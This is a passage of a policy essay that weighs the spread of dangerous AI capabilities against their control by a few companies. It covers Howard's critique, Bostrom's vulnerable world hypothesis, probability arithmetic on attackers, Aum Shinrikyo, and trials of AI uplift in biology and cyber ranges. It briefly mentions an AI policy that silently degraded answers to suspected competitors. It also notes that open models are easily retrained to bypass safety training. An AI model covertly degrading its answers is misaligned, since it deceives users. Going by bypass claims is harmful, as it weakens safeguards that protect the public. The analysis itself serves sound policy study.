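# The Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities Compared with Their Control by a Few

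## The argument and the charge it answers

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should be able to use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and on what terms. Some advocates of AI safety rules want to keep certain abilities away from the general public. Critics answer that such rules would give great power to the few companies and officials who keep access. The advocates reply that if terrorists, criminals and hostile governments gain dangerous abilities, the result will probably be worse than anything a small number of supervised holders would do. People who take both harms seriously disagree about which is worse.

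### Access, weights and the two harms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would help a person cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a power grid's software or coaching an untrained person through making a pathogen. A capability is distinct from the system that has it, since one general-purpose model may write poetry, correct computer code and explain virology using the same parameters. Much of the difficulty in the debate comes from this fact.

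Those numbers, called weights or parameters, are the product of training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A company that keeps its weights private sells access as a service. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a connection for programs known as an API, and the company's computers run the model and send back only the answer. The company can therefore refuse a request or close an account. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs automated checks on users' queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review.

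With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. No company's filter stands between the user and the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safety training before release does not settle the matter, since researchers have shown that a safe open model is surprisingly easy to retrain into complying with harmful requests. (Open weights are also less than open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the standard definition asks for.)

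Closed services are not fully secure either. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, grants that users can trick a closed model into misbehaving. But he adds that attackers find weaknesses in open models much more easily, and that a developer can repair a closed model but not a released one. Some companies also offer tiered access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

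Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability from a few holders to many, whether through release, theft, imitation or falling cost. Nonproliferation is policy that tries to prevent this spread. Its aim is to prevent misuse by many, which is deliberate large-scale harm by any of a large number of people or groups with access. The opposite fear begins with concentrated control, in which a few companies, officials or governments decide who may build or use the most capable AI. Abuse by few is the use of that control to seize power, repress people or dominate other countries. Concentrated control makes such abuse possible but not certain.

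### Howard's charge

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the charge of concentration at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was reviewing "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and either a supervisory authority with power to punish violations or a system of licences.

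Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help with something harmful, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself out of the public's hands and leave people with a narrow service. The company's staff can still study, retrain and use the full model without restriction. If AI becomes enormously powerful, the gap in power between the staff and the public will be enormous too. Howard thinks a licensing board that decides who may build the next model could end up as the most powerful group in the world.

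The other half of the charge is that restriction would fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. A model's weights are a file, and Howard expects thieves to obtain it by blackmail, bribery and deception, after which copying it costs nothing. Those unwilling to steal a model could train a comparable one for about $100 million, by Howard's estimate, which most governments and large companies can afford. Limits on computing power would also fail, on this view, because volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, and a government would have to put surveillance into personal computers to prevent it. Restriction would therefore leave law-abiding people with only the narrow service, while rich or ruthless people had the full model.

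If AI progress levels off, Howard could accept the rules, which would at worst protect some incumbents. His argument concerns the world in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the same world that worries safety advocates. So one cannot dismiss the charge by saying that he underrates AI.

The charge has two weaker points. First, training has become more expensive. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), who shares Howard's worry, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions, which rules out many of the buyers Howard had in mind, at least for the newest capabilities. Second, the two halves of the charge are hard to reconcile. If weights leak as readily as Howard says, until anyone can get them from a darknet site, control does not stay concentrated for long, but if companies keep the weights secure, the ruthless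 don't get them. Both complaints are true only in between those cases, when a criminal syndicate or an intelligence service can get a copy and a university laboratory cannot. That situation is plausible and would be bad to live under.

Howard would regulate the use of AI models instead of requiring licenses. People who do harm with a model would be liable, high-risk applications would have their own rules, and anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He also believes that wide access would strengthen defenders. He objects to the word "proliferation", a term used for nuclear weapons, because people usually call copying software "installing" or "sharing".

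Critics have continued to make the charge since the white paper. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he still objects to a "permissioned frontier" where a handful of private companies decide who may do research. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently degrade the model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The decision troubled him less than the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, extends the point to dissidents and presents open models as their only means of fighting authoritarian governments. Commercial users have a milder version of the same complaint. Three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of the AI that American enterprises use in production through APIs,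 according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. According to Mozilla, the US government had by then debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. But in November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

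### The reply in four premises and a conclusion

Proponents of the reply seldom set it out in full. Reduced to its steps, it has four premises (1 to 4) and a conclusion (5):

1. Advanced AI gives individuals and small groups destructive power that used to require a state or a team of experts.
2. If many people hold that power, some of them will use it.
3. No threat of punishment will deter some of those people.
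4. Courts, rivals and the public can watch and constrain a small number of holders.
5. So the spread of the power carries more expected harm than control of it by a few.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added together. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million both come to ten thousand expected deaths.

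Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the clearest account of how premises 1 and 2 fit together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so now rarely occur in the same person. Someone capable of releasing a plague is probably a trained molecular biologist with a career to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the training. An AI system that can guide the loner through each step removes that protection. The motive may be extremely rare, but one such person among millions of users would be enough to cause mass death.

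Premise 3 is mainly about non-state actors, meaning terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and lone attackers. Proponents often add "rogue states", a label for governments they think are willing to break widely accepted security rules. People disagree about which governments deserve the label.

Each step needs its own evidence. "What AI has added to attack and to defence" tests premise 1, "How the number of capable actors affects the risk" tests premise 2, "Which actors can be deterred" tests premise 3, and "How control by a few can be abused" tests premise 4. The conclusion can be assessed only in "Comparing the expected harms", because it does not follow from the premises even if all four are true. Outsiders might be able to constrain a few holders and still fail to do so. The premises also do not establish the size of either harm, and a permanent dictatorship could be unlikely and still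 outweigh many attacks.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that restriction delays the spread and that the delay is worth what ordinary people give up for it. "How capabilities spread and how long restriction can delay them" examines the first assumption, and "What restrictions cost law-abiding users" examines the second. Finally, both sides tend to assume that avoiding one harm means accepting the other, which Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, call a false dichotomy. If they are right, the charge is much weaker and there is much less need for the reply, so the question in "Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control" may matter more than any single premise.

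### Who is arguing

The people in this debate do not divide neatly into two camps, and several have a stake in the outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The AI Safety Newsletter summarises the paper's programme as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and has advised the AI company xAI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The background idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who hypothesised that some discoveries would by default devastate any civilisation that made them.

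Amodei's company sells closed models and could gain from limits on open ones. Yet he worries more about powerful actors using AI to seize control than about terrorists, and he includes AI companies among those actors. Bengio opposes publishing the weights of future human-level systems, but he insists just as firmly that no person, corporation or government should be in a position to abuse them. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, by researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, lists greater concentration of power among the effects of centralising development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability in every area.) Howard speaks for the critics, who also have commercial interests on their side. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and the World Economic Forum article on owning weights is by an employee of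 Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

Safety researchers had themselves identified the trade-off by the year of Howard's essay. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by those in charge. They warn that governments afraid of bottom-up misuse might overcorrect by turning to intense surveillance and keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. They seek a balance through controls on access to the most dangerous systems, legal liability for developers, and no more monitoring than the risk requires.

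*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) shows the same tension in a table of ratings. Under an American national project to dominate AI, it rates the risk of misuse as low and the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as high. Under light regulation like today's, it rates misuse as high and lock-in as middling. These ratings are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the last one implies that, in their view, leaving AI alone would not remove the risk of concentrated power. One reason, which Bengio gives, is that very few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, whatever anyone does with the weights afterwards.

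### A strong claim and a weak one

The reply's conclusion can mean two things. On the strong reading, spread is worse than control by a few for every capability. On the weak reading, it is worse only for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and are offence-dominant, meaning that attack is easier or cheaper than defence.

The strong claim is very hard to believe. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. It is hard to see who would be safer if a company or a ministry had to approve each diagnosis. The leading proponents do not need the strong claim. In 2024, Bengio wrote that publishing the systems of the day plausibly did more good than harm to safety. He was concerned about later systems, and asked whether anybody would want to post the DNA sequence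 of an extremely dangerous virus, which even a believer in open science could oppose.

The weak claim is far more plausible, but Howard's point about generality is a problem for it. Developers release whole models, not individual capabilities. If the weights that diagnose a crop disease could also help to design a pathogen, a developer can't withhold the second ability without withholding the first, and a rule about a few capabilities becomes a rule about every sufficiently general model. Proponents of the weak claim therefore need a way to separate dangerous capabilities from the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested two in their 2023 overview. Developers could leave biological data out of the training of general-purpose models, or remove the capability from the finished system. Specialised biological models would be kept under separate access controls. The better such methods work, the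 less the weak claim restricts everyone else, but if they fail, it requires nearly as much restriction as the strong one.

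## How the number of capable actors affects the risk

Premise 2 of the reply is that if many people can cause mass death, some of them will. This is simple arithmetic if each capable person has some small chance of attacking in a given year and decides independently of the others. But nobody has measured that chance, and people do not always decide independently.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

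In this imagined history Szilard cannot keep the secret. To persuade other physicists to stay silent he has to tell them why, and others will think of the idea on their own. The government could close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and a few would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy one city after another. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because law and order survive in it. People are no more wicked in this history than in the real one; the only difference is a fact of physics that nobody could have known in advance.

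The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Most people are self-interested, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation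 even if doing so badly harmed them.

He does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. (His remedies, far stronger policing and global governance, come up in "Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control".)

How easy a weapon has to be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The easy nukes in Bostrom's original scenario lie in between. One person could not bomb hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people could each bomb one without coordinating.

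Bostrom says this outcome almost follows from the law of large numbers, the rule that in a big enough group, the share of people who do something is close to the chance that any one of them does it. His only other assumption is that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause it, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that one capable person attacks in a given year, and N the number of capable people. The chance that one of them refrains is 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one attacks is whatever remains:

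P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table takes p to be 1 in 10 million. The figure is illustrative, and so is everything that follows from it.

| People with the capability | Average attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Time until an attack is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | about 690 years |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 7 years |
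| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% | near certainty | about 25 days |

While the probability of at least one attack is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who have the capability, so ten times as many people means about ten times the probability. The probability levels off as it approaches 100 per cent, but the expected number of attacks keeps rising, and expected harm rises with it.

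In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used this formula to model how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. He was trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In his model, the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (N × p). The value of 1 in 10 million a year appears in an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalises. To estimate N, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. He treats them as the pool who could exploit a future technique if someone discovered one, and does not say they could make a civilisation-ending weapon now.

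*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates how civilisation's expected survival changes as an attack gets cheaper and more people can carry it out. It assumes that each capable person or family has a one-in-a-million chance a year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. If the work costs $50 billion, only two dozen people and families can afford it, and the median survival time is almost 29,000 years. At $1 billion, 2,755 can afford it, and the median falls to 251 years. If knowledge alone is enough, all 180,000 scientists who have it can create the plague, and the median is 3.8 years.

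These results depend heavily on p. If the same scientists had a one-in-a-billion chance instead, the median would rise from about four years to about four thousand. The historical record does little to narrow down p. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest use of a biological weapon in modern US history. If 10,000 people had graduated each year for 25 years and all of them could have carried out a mass-casualty attack, they would have had about 3 million person-years in which to do it. By the usual statistical standard, the absence of any such attack would rule out values of p above roughly one in a million a year, but would leave both one in 10 million and one in 10 billion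 open. The assumption that every biology graduate has the ability is also far too generous, and with fewer capable people the record would rule out even less.

### Ability and motive

The formula treats all capable people as alike. In January 2026, Amodei argued that AI could give the skill for mass murder to people who have only the wish. This argument depends on how capable people differ from everyone else. He suggests that skilled people may be less likely than others to want to kill. He names as exceptions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters.

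To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and that one in 10,000 has the skill. (Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, though he offers no measurement.) In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 have the wish. If skill and wish are unrelated, about one person on Earth has both, and if they are negatively correlated, probably nobody does. If everyone gained the skill, the number with both would rise to 8,000, even though no one's intentions had changed. So if Amodei is right, the good behaviour of trained biologists is a poor guide to what would happen once untrained people had the same ability.

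Many terrorists are well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view that ability and malice are negatively correlated. He replies that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed at it will have great ability, whatever the correlation in the general population. He expects less able people to join in once they can, as they already do with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. His reply is sound, but it also means that a list of past attackers can neither confirm nor refute his view, because one would expect educated attackers whether or not the correlation is negative.

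Amodei says the best objection is that a person who could carry out a biological attack might still not want to. Such an attack takes months of patient work, may well infect the attacker, cannot easily single out the people he hates, and offers nothing to someone with military fantasies. Organised groups have their own reasons for restraint. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a study of what COVID-19 means for bioterrorism, suggests that the pandemic may have deterred groups with limited political goals, since a contagious weapon could harm their own supporters and turn them against the group. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. His answer is that most people are busy and don't want to commit it.

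Amodei accepts that the mismatch between motive and method might hold, but he calls it flimsy protection because the motives of disturbed people can change for no reason. Ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have also shown that they will put in a great deal of time and effort. Advances in biology may eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would remove one of the present drawbacks for attackers. Even so, he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. He worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

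The objection is strong for biological weapons, but it doesn't apply to every capability. Breaking into a computer network takes less patience, doesn't make the attacker ill and often pays. Bostrom notes that criminals already cut off cities' public services to extort money, and that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. So p is probably much higher for cyberattacks than for plagues, while the harm from a single attack is usually much lower. An estimate that uses one value of p for all "dangerous capabilities" is therefore meaningless.

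People also disagree about whom to count. Amodei's example is a loner to whom AI gives the skills of a virologist. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about people who already have skills, such as a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher, whom AI could help to overcome the remaining obstacles. On their view, N is closer to the number of working biologists than to the number of people with an internet connection, so the table's rows for small N matter more than those for large N.

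### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement active from 1984 to 1995 under its founder, Shoko Asahara. It had thousands of members, including trained chemists and biologists, and assets estimated at $300 million to $1 billion. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. The philosopher Toby Ord counts 22 deaths from all its chemical attacks.

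The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group has run to date. Amodei writes that Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried and failed to produce both anthrax and Ebola. Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but he was its chief biological expert, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) states. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed members of the cult, concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

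Aum is good evidence that skill and murderous intent can meet, because a charismatic leader recruited people with scientific training and then gave them the motive. For Bostrom, Aum and al-Qaeda show that some groups would probably use a weapon of mass destruction if they could get one. But the outcome supports the sceptics, because the cult had money, specialists and years to work in, and still killed dozens of people rather than the far larger number it intended. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes researchers at the Center for a New American Security, who describe a long run of biological attempts by non-state actors "with limited success". They attribute this to the difficulty of the work, which they think advances in biotechnology are reducing.

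Aum's leader, Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with his followers and rebuild the world, and the cult's doctors planned to preserve medical knowledge for that purpose. The philosopher David Thorstad, drawing on a book by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, uses this evidence in *Epistemics* (2023) to show that writers on extinction have often been wrong to say that Aum wanted to kill everyone. Thorstad adds that a plague that spares one chosen group is much harder to make than one that spares nobody, because most ways of protecting the group would also protect other people.

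One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to *Epistemics* that a group trying to kill everyone but itself might accidentally kill itself too, but still took the main lesson to be that groups seeking total extinction are not a credible threat. Thorstad's correction affects the comparison between misuse by many and abuse by few less than it may seem, because a group that wants to kill most of humanity has motive enough for any catastrophe short of extinction, and would easily meet Bostrom's threshold if it succeeded.

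### When people are not independent draws

Aum's thousands of members did not come to their beliefs separately, so in the formula they were closer to one draw than to several thousand. Suppose a million capable people each have a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming an attacker in a given year. That gives one attacker every ten years on average, and if each person decides independently, the chance of an attack in a given year is 9.5 per cent. If attackers only ever appear in groups of ten, the average number of attackers stays the same, but there is only one group every hundred years on average, and the chance of an attack in a given year drops to about 1 per cent.

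Imitation also bunches attacks together, which is less reassuring. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the decades after, with no new technology to explain the change. Murderers seem to copy one another. If so, a long quiet period is weak evidence about the years after the first successful attack, when the method would be famous. Bostrom expects the same after the first attack with an easy nuke. Bunching matters most for weapons of this kind, which would devastate civilisation only after hundreds of attacks. That many city bombings within a few months may be very unlikely if the attackers act independently, but not if they imitate one another.

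Uncertainty about p, the yearly chance that any one capable person attacks, can lower the estimated risk of an attack. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 5 million or zero, because the weapon may appeal to nobody. The average is 1 in 10 million. Compared with knowing that p is exactly 1 in 10 million, this uncertainty lowers the yearly chance of an attack only from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent if a million people are capable, but from near certainty to 50 per cent if 100 million are. Sotos argues that any spread of p around its average makes the outlook worse. That is correct when individuals differ from each other, but wrong when the uncertainty is about the level of p for everyone. "Someone is bound to do it" is therefore too strong, even for very large numbers of people, unless one is sure that p is above zero for the particular act.

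As access widens, p may also fall. While a weapon is hard to get, those who make the effort include people who want to use it. Those who get it later, as part of a general-purpose product, mostly never think of it as a weapon. Suppose the first 10,000 holders each have a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year, and the next 990,000 each have a 1 in a billion chance. The number of holders has grown a hundredfold, but the yearly risk has only doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Amodei's argument implies that p would rise instead, since he thinks that today's holders are unusually safe and that the newcomers will include the dangerous people. Either could be right for a given capability. On both views, the total risk does not fall as more people gain access, unless some of them use the capability to defend others.

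The risk also depends on how often attempts succeed. The formula counts attacks, and Sotos assumes that the first one never fails. If only one attempt in a hundred works, a million capable people pose about the same risk as 10,000 whose weapons always work. Aum's record suggests that the success rate of biological attacks has been very low. That rate could rise, and "What AI has added to attack and to defence" covers how far AI raises it.

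Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. Nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many such people would need access to a future weapon before one of them devastated civilisation. It might take one, hundreds or many thousands. Halving their number moves it by only three-tenths of a power of ten, so if it was above the threshold before, it will usually remain above it. The same reasoning should apply to access. Halving the number of people with a dangerous capability would achieve little, but keeping that number in the thousands when it would otherwise have reached a hundred million could achieve a great deal.

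### Criticism of the inference

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking, but he was sceptical because nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a trend in the damage done by small actors and found no strong one. The theoretical deadliness of weapons has risen enormously, but Sandberg put nuclear weapons about level with the AK-47 rifle in deadliness per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them.

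One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves don't pay for what they steal. This is a fair objection to measuring danger by cost per dollar, especially for model weights, which a thief can copy for free, but it doesn't show that the missing trend exists.

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not predict a trend, and past trends may give no warning of a dangerous discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Anyone who didn't know the relevant physics would have agreed with him. Two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city if they come together fast enough. A chart of explosive power up to 1944 would not have shown this was possible. Nielsen also imagines a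 planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until they learned enough chemistry to start one, and that fire could burn across the whole planet.

This shows that a dangerous discovery could come without warning, not that one will. Nielsen recognises the difference, and contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without better policing or governance. He treats the two as ends of a range, and suspects that where people stand on it explains much of their disagreement about AI and biology. Hanson's missing data series is modest evidence for the friendly end, but it covers only the technologies people have had so far, and the argument about AI concerns one that they are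 only now getting.

Thorstad disputes a different step in the inference. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. He argues in part that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance rises that one of them has malign intent. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects that Ord merely asks what will happen when the people able to cause a global pandemic include a group like Aum, but has to establish that they ever will. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, yet an expert Thorstad quotes judges that they never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also cites researchers who expect any real bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios.

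A reader replied, correctly, that the state of amateur biology in 2023 is weak evidence about amateur biology in 2085. No present-day study could settle the matter. Thorstad is still right that the burden is to show that the people in a larger pool will have the means to do harm. This is harder than showing that a larger pool is more likely to include someone with malign intent. His argument, however, is about extinction. He mentions a US government report on risky virus research because it doesn't cover existential risk, but the worst case modelled in that report is 80 million casualties, which is bad enough to support the case for nonproliferation.

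Hanson also fears that policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios will go wrong, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. He doubts that anyone can reliably weigh the risk of an engineered plague, which is a reason for more control, against the risk of a permanent tyranny, which is a reason for less, because both are extreme and neither has a track record.

The formula does not automatically favour control by a few, either. Bostrom separates weapons that only someone with very strange values would use from weapons that an ordinary leader might have good reason to use, for example to strike before an enemy does. With a doomsday pathogen, p is tiny and the danger comes from the large number of people who could use it. When a first strike is tempting, p can be high enough that even two holders pose too great a risk. Five governments that each have a 1 per cent chance a year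 of doing something catastrophic pose a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent, about the same as half a million people at 1 in 10 million each. These numbers are again illustrative, and the real ones are disputed even for the Cold War. One estimate that Bostrom cites gives the United States and the Soviet Union less than an even chance of having avoided nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low.

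The number of holders can also be hard to determine. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, for much of the Cold War officers several levels down the chain of command had authority to launch nuclear weapons. The plotters of the attempted coup in August 1991 held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases during the coup.

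## What AI has added to attack and to defence

An increase in the number of capable people is dangerous only if their attacks work. According to premise 1 of the reply, AI makes attacks work for people who would otherwise have failed. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using AI rather than other available means. Someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot, but would have found it in a textbook ten minutes later, has gained almost no uplift.

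The evidence differs between the two fields that worry people most, biology and computer security. In biology, researchers have given models many tests and run a few trials with human beginners, but they have no known AI-assisted mass-casualty attack to study. In computer security, researchers can count real attacks, and their tests of models have developed into elaborate simulations, but they have seldom measured how much better a human attacker does with a model than without one.

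### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models have done very well on exams. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialities and free to search the internet, got about 22 per cent right. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent right and outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

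In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get useful help from language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. Almost 90 per cent of participants said that safeguards had caused them little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

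The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted five harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of a virus researcher. About four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against about five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.6.

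This is the best evidence yet on premise 1 for biology, and sceptics can fairly cite it. Knowing what to do is different from being able to do it by hand, which fits Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make a biological weapon even with trained staff. But the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. When only one beginner in twenty succeeds without AI, doubling the success rate would add four successes in a group of 77, and a trial of this size would usually fail to detect that. Yet it would also double the expected harm. The participants were beginners using models from mid-2025. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about people who already have laboratory skills.

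Developers had to decide how to treat their models before the results of either trial with novices came out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons. Anthropic had run a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Two months later OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In January 2026 Amodei said Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

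Both companies presented these decisions as precautions. The decisions reflect how much doubt the companies would tolerate and do not prove that the models are dangerous, although they are sometimes cited as proof. A written plan is the same kind of evidence as an exam result, because graders judged it on paper and nobody had to carry it out. In biology, then, AI has given beginners a great deal of knowledge and perhaps a modest amount of practical ability, judging by models that are now more than a year old.

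### Zero Energy

The gap between passing an exam and doing the actual work is narrower in computer security than in laboratory science, which requires physical work a model can't do. A model can type commands, read the output and try again, which is most of what a human intruder does.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range based on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from a security firm, and the UK's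 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but nobody deliberately put one in Zero Energy.

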